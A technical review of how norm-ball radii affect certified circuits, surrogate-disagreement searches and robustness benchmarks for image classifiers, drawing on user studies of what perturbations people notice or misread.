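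The certified circuits held in 100 percent of cases, but the algorithm guarantees this by construction. The failure rate of the other circuits is more informative, though it needs careful interpretation. Despite its name, the sampling-based method draws no points from the ball around an image. It checks each circuit on only three images, and the circuit is then tested on the balls around them. Greedy removal also makes failure more likely, because it keeps deleting components while the gap between circuit and network stays within the tolerance on those images, and so tends to stop close to the limit. If the limit is 2.0, a circuit with a gap of 1.9 at an image passes, but a very small perturbation can push it over. The percentages also count a gap of 2.01 as a failure just as they do a gap of 20.

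The result also depends on which outputs researchers compare. In another MNIST test, Hadad and colleagues required the predicted class to lead the runner-up by at least half of the network's original lead. Sampling-based circuits built to this standard held in 73 percent of cases and averaged 5.2 neurons, compared with 12.0 for the certified circuits. Under a stricter standard, which limited the change in all ten scores to 4.0, only 6 percent held.

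Greedy removal needs at least one proof per component, which limits the method to small networks. The CIFAR-10 network has five convolutional layers. Verifiers can handle larger networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes one with 19 convolutional layers and allows 100 seconds per image. But that is the time for one question about one image, and the network's designers used a simple verification method during training. Finding a circuit in a network of that size would require a proof for each filter.

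### Realistic values inside the network

A component may never output zero on real images, so zero-patching it can put later layers in a state that no photograph would produce. Hadad and colleagues address this with a second guarantee, called patching robustness. They keep the image fixed and replace the outputs of the excluded components with those that the full network produces on another input z in a ball around the image. The circuit must stay within the tolerance for every such z.

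Between 38 percent (GTSRB) and 58 percent (MNIST) of circuits built with zero-patching met this requirement. With mean patching, the range was 33 to 63 percent. On CIFAR-10, the verifier ran out of time in 31 percent of batches, so those figures are less certain.

This avoids the arbitrary zero by using internal values that the network really produces, but the inputs that produce them are realistic only if the norm ball contains realistic inputs. For three of the four collections, the researchers chose a larger radius than for the input test (0.03 instead of 0.015 on CIFAR-10, for instance) to reflect the greater variability of internal values.

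### How the radius determines the circuit

Hadad and colleagues say that too small a radius gives trivial circuits, while too large a radius allows perturbed inputs that no longer resemble the data. They took their radii from ranges common in earlier verification work or chose them by trial to balance circuit size against robustness.

In one MNIST search, they required both guarantees at once, with a radius of 0.01 for the inputs and 0.012 for the patched values, and got a trivial circuit with no components. Such a circuit outputs the network's score at some other point z in the ball, so it meets the definition whenever that score varies by no more than the tolerance of 2.0 across the ball. With zero-patching, shrinking the ball instead brings the test over the ball closer to the test on the three images, and the certified circuit loses its advantage over the sampling-based one.

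At the other end, the certified circuit approaches the whole network. On MNIST, with the tolerance at 2.0, the results were as follows:

| Radius | In grey levels | Certified circuit, of 34 neurons | Sampling-based circuits that held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 1.3 | 14.5 | 46.0% |
| 0.009 | 2.3 | 15.8 | 25.3% |
| 0.010 | 2.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% |
| 0.050 | 12.8 | 28.8 | 0% |

(The study also gives the number of neurons as 31, but the three layers have 13, 11 and 10, which add up to 34.) On TaxiNet, the average circuit certified at a radius of 0.01 contained 7.9 of the 8 filters. A circuit that includes almost every filter explains very little, so whether the method finds a useful circuit depends on the radius.

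Some of this growth comes from components that the circuit does not need. The MNIST test concerns only the score of the correct class, which depends on 25 neurons, the 24 hidden ones and one output neuron. Removing any of the other nine output neurons leaves that score unchanged, so a verifier with unlimited time would approve the removal at any radius. Yet at a radius of 0.05 the average circuit has 28.8 neurons. On average, nearly four of them must be there only because the verifier ran out of time before proving that they could be removed.

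In the ReluDiff experiments, the single-network verifiers failed at this same task of proving that two identical calculations agree. The running time fits the same explanation, since at 0.05 it averaged 1,700 seconds, or 50 seconds per neuron, which is more than the limit for one query. Some of the hidden neurons may have stayed in the circuit for the same reason.

Wu and colleagues saw both effects when they explained predictions by pixels. Their method looks for a set of pixels that, if held fixed, keeps the prediction the same however the others change, by up to ε each. When they switched to a faster verifier that more often fails to reach an answer, the average set on MNIST grew from 181 to 331 pixels. The radius also mattered. For one handwritten 0, no pixel had to stay fixed at a radius of 0.01, so the explanation was empty. In a similar study, *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher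 and colleagues, 2025), the average set grew from 59 to 219 pixels when the radius was raised from 0.007 to 0.012.

Earlier verification work does not settle which radius to use. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021) describes benchmarks with radii from 0.004 to 0.05 for MNIST alone. There is therefore precedent for every radius in the table above, although the certified circuit has less than half of the network's neurons at one end of the table's range and 85 percent at the other.

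The designers of these benchmarks sometimes chose radii for difficulty rather than realism. The CIFAR-10 network in the circuit study comes from this competition, where it had a radius of 2/255 and a larger network had 1/255. Bak and colleagues report that these radii were meant to make the problems appropriately difficult. Another benchmark sets a separate radius for each image, between the point where a simple proof method starts to fail and the point where an attack starts to succeed. A radius chosen this way depends on the strength of the network and the verifiers, so it would change if either improved, even if the photographs stayed the same.

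The same thing happens in work on explanations. Bassan and colleagues used a radius of 0.01 for GTSRB traffic signs but only 0.001 for CIFAR-10, because they found their CIFAR-10 network was not very robust. The circuit study, which shares two authors with theirs, uses 0.001 for GTSRB, a tenth of the earlier radius, and 0.015 for a different CIFAR-10 network, fifteen times the earlier radius. If these radii marked the point where a photograph stops being realistic, they should not depend on the network that classifies it.

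### A radius below one grey level

A more basic problem is that each GTSRB ball contains only one 8-bit image, the photograph at its centre. The radius is 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about a quarter of one grey level (1/255, or about 0.0039). Any other 8-bit image differs from the photograph by at least one full grey level in at least one value, so it lies outside the ball.

Hadad and colleagues do not state how they scaled or resized the photographs, and either could affect this calculation. The usual alternatives to the 0–1 scale strengthen the conclusion, because a radius of 0.001 then covers a smaller part of one grey level. A grey level is 0.0078 if values run from −1 to 1, and 0.0157 if researchers divide the 0–1 values by their standard deviation, say 0.25.

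Resizing can make the steps finer. GTSRB photographs come in many sizes, while the network takes images of 32 × 32 pixels. If software shrinks a 64 × 64 photograph by averaging each block of four pixels, without rounding the averages to 8 bits, then raising one of the four pixels by one grey level raises the average by a quarter of a level, or 0.00098, which just fits within the radius. The ball then does contain other photographs, but in each of the 1,024 blocks, and for each of the three colours, the four values must add up to within one grey level of the original total. Two shots of the same sign taken a moment apart would be unlikely to meet that condition in every block.

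On the 0–1 scale, the other radii allow each value in an 8-bit image to differ from the original by up to one grey level on TaxiNet, two on MNIST and three on CIFAR-10. Only the GTSRB radius is below 1/255, the limit that Goodfellow and colleagues derived from the precision of digital images.

One of the study's illustrations compares a photograph of a roundabout sign with a version perturbed by at most 0.001, on which the sampling-based circuit fails. Hadad and colleagues computed heat maps of the image regions that mattered most to the network and to each circuit. The sampling-based circuit's map shifted between the two images, while the certified circuit's map barely changed, although the certified circuit was smaller (26 filters against 35). However, if the original is on the 8-bit grid, saving the perturbed version as an ordinary image file restores the original, because every value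 rounds back to where it started.

### What the network will meet

Nearly three quarters of the sampling-based GTSRB circuits failed somewhere in these balls. They failed on realistic inputs if "realistic" means that a person could not tell the input from a real photograph, or would give it the same label, since nobody can see a quarter of a grey level. But if it means that a camera and ordinary software would produce the input, the circuits may not have failed on anything the network will ever receive. Wu and colleagues suggest that a suitable radius can ensure that counterexamples "will always be from the input data distribution". With 8-bit images, a radius of 0.001 ensures this only because the ball contains no image except the original.

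As with the compressed digit networks, the proof covers only near-copies of the test images, not the same road sign from another angle or in other light. Hadad and colleagues evaluated each circuit only around the images they built it from, so they did not test whether a circuit built from three pictures of a sign matches the network on a fourth. There is a real risk that it does not, since *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that circuits found by earlier methods depend strongly on the images chosen to find them and often fail to transfer to other kinds of data. To address this, it reruns the search on random subsets of the images and certifies which components stay in, so its guarantee covers changes to the data set rather than to the pixels.

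Defenders of the norm ball can reply that a disagreement between the circuit and the network matters even on an input that will never occur, because a circuit is a claim about how the network computes its answer. If their outputs differ by more than the tolerance on any input, the excluded components contribute something that the circuit lacks.

The reply is sound, but how much researchers learn from a disagreement depends on the gap at the photograph itself. If the gap changes linearly within the small GTSRB ball, it can grow by at most 0.001 times the sum of its absolute gradients over the 3,072 input values. To grow from 0 to the tolerance of 5, it needs a sum of 5,000, or an average of 1.6 per value. The circuit would then match the network on the photograph but diverge very steeply nearby, a serious fault that testing the photograph alone would miss. To grow from 4.9 to 5, the gap needs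 a sum of only 100, or 0.03 per value. The excluded components would then already change the score by 4.9 on the photograph, and researchers would learn almost nothing more from the perturbation. Greedy removal makes this second case more likely. The study records only whether each circuit passed, so its percentages do not distinguish the two cases.

On CIFAR-10, the network itself also makes mistakes inside the balls. According to Bak and colleagues, it classifies 69 percent of test images correctly, but only 55 percent after an attack with a budget of 2/255. About a fifth of its correct answers therefore become wrong somewhere within that distance, and the circuit study's radius is almost twice as large if both use the 0–1 scale. The definition compares the circuit with the network rather than with the correct labels, so where a perturbation makes the network's score for "bird" collapse,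 a certified circuit's score must stay within 2.0 of it. This is useful for explaining the network's errors, but it can add components that play little part in how the network recognises ordinary birds.

Hadad and colleagues examined one such component, a first-layer filter that was in the certified circuit for a picture of a bird but not in the sampling-based one. Much of the adversarial perturbation lay in the lower part of the picture, below the bird. The three filters that the circuits shared responded negatively or weakly there, while the additional filter responded strongly and positively. The researchers suggest that it may help to stabilise the signal in the perturbed region. The filter could be part of how the network recognises birds in general, or it could matter only under this kind of noise. Removing it and comparing the circuit with the network on other, unaltered photographs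 of birds would help to show which.

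## User studies of digits and photographs altered within a norm budget

The proofs in the last two sections cover every input in a ball, whether or not it still looks like a digit or a road sign. Sharif and colleagues tested how people perceive such inputs in three online studies, one each for the L0, L2 and L-infinity norms, with 399 participants in total.

The researchers showed the original and altered pictures to separate groups, so that nobody could carry an answer over from one version to the other, and asked everyone to choose the best of ten labels. They did not ask how similar two pictures were, because pictures can be similar in many ways (both may contain the colour blue, for instance). If one group calls the original a cat and the other calls the altered version a frog, the two pictures do not look alike. Matching labels are weaker evidence that the pictures do look alike, since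 people would also recognise a cat behind visible static.

Each study had three groups. One saw unaltered pictures, another saw pictures altered to fool a network but not people, and the third saw pictures altered to fool both. All the attacks targeted robust networks from Mądry and colleagues.

For L0, the researchers used 75 MNIST digits. A standard attack fooled the network on 68 of them, changing 4.9 percent of the pixels on average. A team member also edited the digits by hand in a photo editor, while watching the network's output, to mislead people as well as the network. These edits changed 4.5 percent of the pixels on average, or about 35 of 784.

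For each of the other two norms, the researchers took 100 CIFAR-10 photographs and ran nearly the same gradient attack twice. They steered one run towards pictures with high structural similarity (SSIM) to the original and the other towards low SSIM. The table shows how often participants chose the correct label of the original picture.

| Norm and budget | Untouched | Altered to fool the network only | Altered to fool people too |
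|---|---|---|---|
| L0, under 5% of pixels on average (MNIST) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, 6 (CIFAR-10) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity, 0.1 (CIFAR-10) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

Guessing among ten labels would give 10 percent accuracy. People scored only 3 percent on the hand-edited digits, so they were reading a different digit rather than guessing. They were also nearly as confident as the people who saw the originals (4.19 against 4.47 on a five-point scale). The edits therefore changed the label while leaving images that look like real digits.

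For the misleading photographs, confidence fell to about 3 in both studies, from 4.3 and 4.5 for the originals, which suggests that many of these pictures were hard to recognise rather than convincing pictures of something else. The distinction matters for a disagreement search because a surrogate for a digit-reading network should still handle an 8 that has become a clear 3, whereas the norm ball was meant to exclude unrecognisable photographs.

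Both kinds of altered photograph had the same budget, so whether people can still recognise the picture depends on which point in the norm ball the search finds, not on the budget. Sharif and colleagues stress that existing attacks may well produce imperceptible changes, because factors other than the norm also constrain them. A disagreement search moves towards inputs on which the network and the surrogate differ, and its objective favours neither high nor low SSIM. The misleading photographs therefore show how poor an input within the budget can be, but not what a search typically returns, so researchers who find a disagreement have to look at the input itself.

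### Larger budgets than usual

Both CIFAR-10 budgets were large. An L-infinity budget of 0.1 is 25.5/255, about three times the usual 8/255, and an L2 budget of 6 is twelve times the usual 0.5. An L2 perturbation of 6 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes every value by about 28/255.

Sharif and colleagues took their L-infinity budget of 0.1 from Goodfellow and colleagues. They found no published limit for imperceptible L2 changes, so they chose 6 by trial and cited the 89 percent accuracy as support. The L-infinity budget looks too loose even by their own test, because accuracy fell by 12 points on the photographs they had altered with the aim of making them look unchanged.

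They grant that people may be impossible to fool at lower thresholds, though attacks on networks might then fail too. Their CIFAR-10 results therefore do not show whether people misread photographs at 8/255. The L0 result is harder to dismiss, because the hand edits changed no more pixels on average than the standard attack did.

People notice changes of 8/255, the usual budget, even if they can still name the object. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked 330 people to judge whether bird photographs of 224 × 224 pixels contained a perturbation. Participants nearly always missed changes of 1/255, but they detected most changes of 4/255 and over 80 percent of those at 8/255. The task was easier than spotting such noise unprompted, because participants had been shown examples beforehand and saw several versions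 of the same bird.

### Digits that become other digits

Editing digits by hand is slow. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, automated the process to study what they call invariance-based adversarial examples. Let O(x) be the label that people give to x. An altered input x′ is such an example for a network f if

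f(x′) = f(x), O(x′) ≠ O(x) and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

This reverses the usual adversarial example, because people's answer changes and the network's does not.

Under L0, the method works as follows:

1. Take a test digit, say an 8, and compare it with all training digits of other classes. Rotate each of these by up to 20 degrees, shift it by up to 6 pixels, and also try shearing and resizing it.
2. Choose the version closest to the 8, say a 3.
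3. Mark the pixels where the two differ by more than half the brightness range, and group them into regions.
4. Apply every combination of these regions to the 8, and use a generative model (a network that has learned what digits look like) to pick a convincing 3 that needs few changes.

The successful examples changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. The L-infinity method is simpler and moves each pixel of the original towards a chosen target digit by at most the budget. Neither version depends on the network under test, so researchers can use the same digits to test any network.

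Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. The same five researchers extended the work a year later in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020). They added a larger budget and digits that one of them had edited by hand.

| Change to the digit | Digits that people read differently |
|---|---|
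| L0, by algorithm | 55% |
| L-infinity 0.3, by algorithm | 21% |
| L-infinity 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L-infinity 0.4, by algorithm | 37% |
| L-infinity 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The two papers count success slightly differently. The later one reports that at least 70 percent of the labellers agreed on a new label for 55 of the 100 L0 digits, on the old label for 34, and on neither for 18, but these counts add up to 107. The earlier paper gives 48, 34 and 18, so 55 is probably the number of digits for which a new label got the most votes. Requiring 70 percent agreement lowers the algorithm's success rate at an L-infinity budget of 0.3 from 21 to 14 percent.

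Even the lower figures are a problem for the usual MNIST budget of 0.3, which is supposed to allow only changes that leave the digit the same. They are also lower bounds, since a better algorithm or a more skilful editor might change more digits.

The jump between 0.3 and 0.4 makes sense if we consider an editor who wants to remove one stroke and add another. With a budget of 0.3, the old stroke stays at least 0.4 brighter than the new one. With a budget of 0.4, the gap can shrink to 0.2, so the two strokes are almost equally visible.

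These results have little bearing on the much smaller norm balls used in the comparisons of compressed networks and circuits. At a radius of 0.01, a new stroke would have 1 percent of full brightness, which is too faint to see.

### Robust networks and the old label

If the norm ball around a digit contains an image that people read as a different digit, robust training teaches the network to mislabel that image. Tramèr and colleagues tested this on altered digits that people had labeled differently from the originals. An ordinary network agreed with people's new labels on 80 percent of the L0 digits, while five robust networks agreed on 27 to 58 percent. On the L-infinity digits, at a budget of 0.3, the ordinary network agreed on 33 percent and the robust ones on 0 to 19 percent.

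These comparisons need some caution. The algorithm had succeeded on only 21 digits at 0.3, so 33 percent is seven digits. The results also depend on which ordinary network is used. In the earlier paper, Jacobsen and colleagues used one that agreed with people on 54 percent of the L0 digits, slightly less often than two of the robust networks did. On the L-infinity digits, that network and four of the five robust networks never agreed with people.

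In a more controlled experiment, Tramèr and colleagues trained networks of the same design with L-infinity budgets from 0 to 0.4. Networks trained with larger budgets agreed less often with people on the altered digits. Even networks robust only to changes below 0.1 did worse than the one without robust training.

Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), an independent group, saw the same effect in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*. They tested a network on the hand-edited digits before and after robust training with a budget of 0.3. The network's agreement with people fell from 80.0 to 57.9 percent, while its accuracy on ordinary test digits fell only from 99.9 to 96.2 percent.

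A network with proven robustness within a norm budget can still label altered digits differently from people. Tramèr and colleagues examined a network certified to give the original label for 87 percent of the MNIST test digits under any change within an L-infinity budget of 0.4. On 100 digits that an algorithm had altered within this budget, the network gave the original label 96 percent of the time, but its labels matched people's only 63 percent of the time. On hand-edited digits, they matched 12 percent of the time.

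People read 37 percent of the algorithm's digits and 88 percent of the hand-edited ones differently from the originals, so a network that never changed its answer would score 63 percent on the first set and 12 percent on the second. The proof is correct, but it assumes that the original label remains correct throughout the norm ball.

MNIST contains few digits of this kind, so ordinary test accuracy does not reveal the problem. Its digits are centred, straightened and nearly black and white, so a network can give the same label to every image within a large distance of a digit and still do well on the test set. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that such a network relies on features that predict the label in MNIST but do not define it. For example, the number of bright pixels is fairly predictive of an 8 in MNIST but presumably would not be in handwriting in general.

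### Agreement where both models miss the change

A disagreement search compares the surrogate's outputs with the network's and doesn't use human judgments. If the norm ball around an image of a 3 contains an image that is clearly a 5, and both models classify that image as a 3, the search misses the error because the models agree.

In one sense this result is correct, since a faithful surrogate should reproduce the network's mistakes. But agreement throughout the ball is poor evidence that the surrogate captures how the network classifies digits. A simple list of labels could match the certified network on the 87 percent of test digits covered by the certificate. A surrogate that gave every point in a ball the label of the digit at its centre would choose the same class as the network throughout all of these balls, yet it would contain no information about how the network distinguishes a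 3 from a 5. Comparing exact scores would be a harder test, but robust training also tends to flatten the scores inside the ball.

Two models that use different features can agree for the same reason. A toy task from Tramèr and colleagues, reduced here to two features, shows how. Let the label z be +1 or −1. The feature x₁ equals z/2, so its sign defines the label. The feature x₂ equals z for nearly all of the collected data, but in the wider world it is almost unrelated to z. Now suppose that the network and its surrogate are

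f(x) = sign(x₂ + 3x₁) and g(x) = sign(x₂).

Within an L-infinity budget of 0.6 around the data point (0.5, 1), x₁ is at least −0.1 and x₂ is at least 0.4, so x₂ + 3x₁ is at least 0.1. Both models therefore output +1 throughout this ball, although the true label changes to −1 wherever x₁ is negative. The same happens, with the signs reversed, around (−0.5, −1).

At (−0.5, 1), however, the network correctly outputs −1 and the surrogate outputs +1. Such inputs are rare in the collected data but make up almost half of the cases with x₂ = 1 in the wider world. The surrogate lacks the feature that defines the label, and a search restricted to balls around typical data points cannot detect the omission.

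Researchers can check for the problem by measuring how much the network's output varies inside the ball. If it hardly varies, a surrogate can easily agree with it, and researchers learn little about the network from that agreement.

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) offers some indirect evidence of how often two networks would miss the same change, using changes much larger than the usual budgets. Borji altered images by at least a chosen L2 distance while one network kept its correct answer with near-total confidence, then showed them to a second, independently trained network. The second network gave the same answer on about 97 percent of the MNIST digits and 36 percent of the CIFAR-10 photographs. For photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of web images, the figure was about 10 percent at a minimum distance of 30, 1 percent at 60 and zero at 100.

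For photographs, then, one network is often insensitive to changes that a second network would detect. The MNIST figure is ambiguous because Borji thinks the altered digits keep much of the structure that defines their class, in which case both networks may be right. Researchers also fit a surrogate to the original network's outputs or cut it out of the original, so it is more likely than an independent network to be insensitive to the same changes.

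### No value of p fits what people notice

Sharif and colleagues tested three norms on small pictures, at budgets they had to choose in advance, and counted a change only if it made people name the picture differently. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019), Sen, Zhu and colleagues point out that people notice changes to a normal-sized photograph that are far too small to make them call it something else. The researchers asked whether any L-p norm, with any radius, can mark the point at which a change becomes noticeable.

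They deliberately chose a lenient hypothesis, in which each photograph can have its own threshold but the same value of p must work for all photographs. If the hypothesis is true, all just noticeable changes to a given photograph should have the same L-p norm.

The researchers used three photographs, of a panda, a macaw and a cat, at 299 × 299 pixels, and prepared ten patterns of change for each, two of which came from attacks on a network. Participants saw the original photograph, pressed an arrow key to strengthen the pattern step by step, and stopped when the picture looked just noticeably different. They could go back to the original at any time. The researchers included four trials in which the picture changed abruptly at step 20, to catch people who were clicking through without looking. Of 68 participants, 42 stopped within two steps of the jump all four times, and the analysis uses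 only their answers.

Eight of the patterns change s values of the photograph by the same amount a and leave the rest alone. The L-p norm of such a change is

a · s^(1/p).

If two patterns change the same number of values, then for any p above zero their norms are equal exactly when the amount of change per value, a, is equal. If such a norm predicted what people notice, they would notice both patterns at the same a. One pair of patterns that people notice at different amounts is therefore enough to rule out every p above zero. The table gives the median amounts, in 255ths, at which participants noticed the change.

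| Photograph | Pattern | Values changed | Just noticeable amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Red values of scattered pixels | 288 | 62 |
| Cat | Red values around the eyes | 288 | 37 |
| Panda | Red values of scattered pixels | 288 | 57.5 |
| Panda | All three colours of scattered pixels | 288 | 31 |
| Panda | Box in the centre | 30,603 | 6 |
| Panda | Whole picture | 268,203 | 9.5 |

People noticed changes around the cat's eyes much sooner than scattered ones, and they noticed changes to all three colours of a pixel sooner than changes to red alone. The last two rows conflict with the norms in another way. Participants needed a larger amount to notice a change to the whole panda than to a box inside it, but no L-p norm allows a larger amount when more values change. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edge of the box stood out against the black and white fur.

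Separate tests ruled out L0. Of all the measures tested, the L3 norm gave just noticeable changes the most consistent size, but its values still varied considerably. Three alternatives to the L-p norms, including SSIM, also failed.

The study covers only three photographs, and its participants knew the originals, which people usually don't when they judge whether a picture is real. Its results rule out a ball that contains all the unnoticeable changes and no others, but not a ball so small that nobody notices anything inside it. In the cat photograph, for example, the median participant noticed a change to a large central box at 12/255 and a change to a small box at 35/255. An L-infinity budget of 10/255 keeps both below the median threshold, but it excludes larger changes to the small box that most participants would have missed.

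The same conflict arises when a change alters the correct label. Jacobsen and colleagues show a photograph in which a strawberry has replaced a tennis ball, a change with an L2 norm of 23.2. A nearly invisible perturbation of the same photograph has a norm of 24.3, so any L2 budget that allows the perturbation also allows the strawberry. Both norms are about twice the 12.2 that results from changing every value of a 224 × 224 image by 8/255, so this example involves a large budget, but replacing a smaller object takes a smaller change.

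Tramèr and colleagues prove that a better formula for distance cannot easily solve this. They call a distance aligned with people's labels if every input is closer to all inputs with the same label than to any input with a different label. With such a distance, anyone could classify every input correctly by keeping one labelled example of each class and giving each new input the label of the nearest example. Conversely, a perfect classifier yields an aligned distance, which is 0 for two inputs of the same class and 1 otherwise. Finding an aligned distance is therefore as hard as solving the classification task.

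Without a user study, researchers can still choose a radius smaller than the smallest change that would alter a particular image's label, but that radius differs from image to image. Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits are easier to turn into each other than others, so a budget that is safe for one digit may be too large for another.

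## Perturbations found through robust networks that change what people see

The 2018 user studies used larger budgets than usual, so they did not show whether a change of 8/255 can alter what people see in a photograph. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found that it sometimes can. They trained a large robust network on 500 million synthetic images and some real CIFAR-10 photographs. It correctly classified 93.68 percent of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images before any attack. AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, reduced this to 73.71 percent at a budget of 8/255, leaving 2,629 images misclassified.

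Three members of the research team labelled these 2,629 attacked images and marked each answer as low or high confidence. GPT-4, a general-purpose OpenAI model that accepts images, gave a fourth label. The researchers called an image valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid. To estimate human accuracy on the whole attacked test set, the researchers assumed people would label the other 7,371 images correctly.

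| | All attacked images | Invalid images removed |
|---|---|---|
| Number of images | 10,000 | 9,273 |
| Accuracy of the network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Estimated accuracy of people | 90.46% | 96.46% |

The researchers removed images because the raters had failed on them, so the estimate for people had to go up. Its rise from 90.46 to 96.46 percent is therefore not independent evidence.

The 90.46 percent could be wrong in either direction. It is too high if people also mislabel some of the 7,371 images that the network got right. It is too low as a measure of how people do under the attack if it counts mistakes they would have made anyway. The 2,629 images that the network got wrong include 632 that it misclassified before any attack, and many of those are probably hard for people too. The raters labelled about 64 percent of the attacked images correctly, 25 percent lower than their accuracy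 on the unaltered versions. If that means percentage points, they mislabelled 11 percent of the same images before the attack; if it means a relative drop, they mislabelled 15 percent. Either way, the attack accounts for roughly six of the 9.5 points of human error.

There were only three raters, and they were not independent because they belonged to the research team. They also knew that the images had been attacked. The researchers put some of the images in an online quiz so that others could check the result.

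The validity rule probably lets some unclear images through. Suppose an image looks like something between a horse and a dog, and each of the four raters picks one of the two at random. At least two will pick the original label 69 percent of the time, which is enough for the image to count as valid.

Bartoldson and colleagues had a separate reason to expect a ceiling near 90 percent. They fitted a formula to their training runs that predicts a network's loss, a measure of its error on ordinary and attacked images, from its number of weights N and the number of training images D. For synthetic training images as good as real ones, the formula is

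L = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89/D^0.23 + 0.48.

With unlimited N and D, the predicted loss falls to 0.48. The researchers convert loss to accuracy under attack with the line 1.2575 − 0.7496 L, which gives 89.8 percent, close to the estimate for people. They suggest that invalid images explain the limit. The match may be partly luck, because a second formula levels off at a loss of 0.52, which the same line converts to 87 percent, and both formulas extrapolate far beyond the networks the researchers trained.

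Networks have come little closer to that ceiling since. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust networks, ranks the 73.71 percent network first for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, as does *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). A modified version called MeanSparse scored 75.28 percent under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to its design lowered its score to 73.10 percent. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 98 robust networks in this category of the leaderboard, the newest from 2024.

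### Deceptive and ambiguous images

Bartoldson and colleagues distinguish two kinds of invalid image. A deceptive image clearly shows an object of another class, while an ambiguous image shows no object clearly. They counted an image as deceptive if the network and most of the people gave it the same wrong label, and 39 percent of the invalid images, about 280, qualified.

Guessing cannot explain the deceptive images. If three people chose among the ten classes at random, at least two would match the network's wrong answer only 3 percent of the time. In the published examples, the perturbations seem to add features of birds, deer or dogs. A cat has become a bird, for instance, and a horse has become a dog. The attack does this by altering edges, textures and colours, and one rater said it sometimes blurred part of the object into the background.

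Both kinds are failures for a robustness benchmark, because the label copied from the original is no longer right, but they differ for a disagreement search. Suppose a search starts from a photograph of a cat and ends at an image that people see as a bird. The network classifies it as a bird, and the surrogate still classifies it as a cat. The disagreement stands because researchers can compare the two outputs without a correct label, and the network should be able to handle this picture of a bird like any other. Researchers who scored the models against the old label would mark the surrogate right and the network wrong, even though the network's output matches what people see.

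An ambiguous image is harder to defend as a test input. It has no correct label, and the network's output may depend on accidents of its training. A surrogate could fail to reproduce that output and still describe very well how the network recognises clear pictures.

The line between the two is not sharp, because real photographs can be unclear too, as the raters' mistakes on unaltered images suggest. A network that will be used on blurred pictures needs a surrogate that matches it on blurred pictures. The study also did not test whether the deceptive images looked like real photographs. The raters had to choose one of ten labels, and people can see a bird in a picture while also noticing smears that no camera would produce. A deceptive image is therefore a fair test input only if it also passes as a photograph, which researchers can check by asking the raters a second question.

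Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing from the benchmark any images that AutoAttack can make invalid. Doing so would help a disagreement search less, because whether a photograph comes to look like something else depends on the perturbation, and a search on a different pair of models will find a different perturbation.

### Photographs of ordinary size

CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, so an object may consist of a few blurry patches that a small change can rearrange. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested photographs of 224 × 224 pixels from nine broad classes: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect.

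The researchers designed the perturbations with projected gradient steps on a "guide" network. All four guides were ResNet50s, one with ordinary training and three with robust training at L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. In one experiment, the attack pushed the guide's prediction away from the original class and towards any other. In the other, it pushed the prediction towards one chosen class. They then showed the pictures, each for a fifth of a second, to 119 people online and asked them to pick one of the nine classes.

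People sometimes press a button without having looked. To correct for this, Gaziv and colleagues mixed in pictures of a blue circle or triangle, which any attentive person gets right, and used them to estimate each participant's rate γ of random answers. If a participant chose a class with frequency q, the corrected frequency is

p = (q − γ/9) / (1 − γ).

The correction was small, since the average rate of random answers was about 5 percent.

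When the perturbations had an L2 budget of 30 and the guide was trained at a budget of 3, about 90 percent of people's answers no longer named the original class. When the attack aimed at a chosen class, people picked that class 60 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for random guessing. Perturbations from the ordinary guide, with the same budget and algorithm, hardly affected people's answers.

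Random noise of the same size did almost nothing either. *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs* reports in its supplement an error rate of 11.6 percent on clean photographs and 13.4 percent with random perturbations of up to 30. Moving each photograph in a straight line towards a real picture of the target class, up to the full budget, also left people's answers unchanged. So nearly all perturbations of this size have little effect on what people see, including those towards a real photograph of another class, but a search guided by a robust network can find the rare exceptions.

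The number 30 is easier to judge next to other distances in the same space of 150,528 values:

| L2 length | Change per value if spread evenly, in 255ths | What it corresponds to |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | A common budget for robust training |
| 9 | 6 | People begin to see the chosen class |
| 12.2 | 8 | Corners of the L-infinity ball of 8/255 |
| 30 | 20 | Main results of the study |
| about 130 | 85 | Typical distance between two photographs |
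| 388 | 255 | Largest possible distance |

An L2 budget of 30 is ten times the usual training budget, but less than a quarter of the distance from one photograph to another. A perturbation that uses the full budget is well outside the L-infinity ball of radius 8/255, where no point is more than 12.2 from the centre in L2 distance. The headline figures therefore apply to an unusually large norm ball, and the results at smaller budgets on the curve are more relevant to anyone who relies on the usual ones.

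Gaziv and colleagues looked for the smallest budget at which people picked the chosen class more than 10 percent of the time. It was 9 for the guide trained at a budget of 3, and 11 for the guide trained at 10. Ten percent is well above the rate for clean photographs, where people can see the picture and are not guessing. Their error rate there is 11.6 percent, spread over eight wrong classes, so they pick any particular wrong class only about 1.5 percent of the time. At a budget of 9, the perturbation therefore has a real effect on a minority of answers. At a budget of 3, the targeted effect is below the 10 percent mark, and the experiments give little reason to worry about balls of that size.

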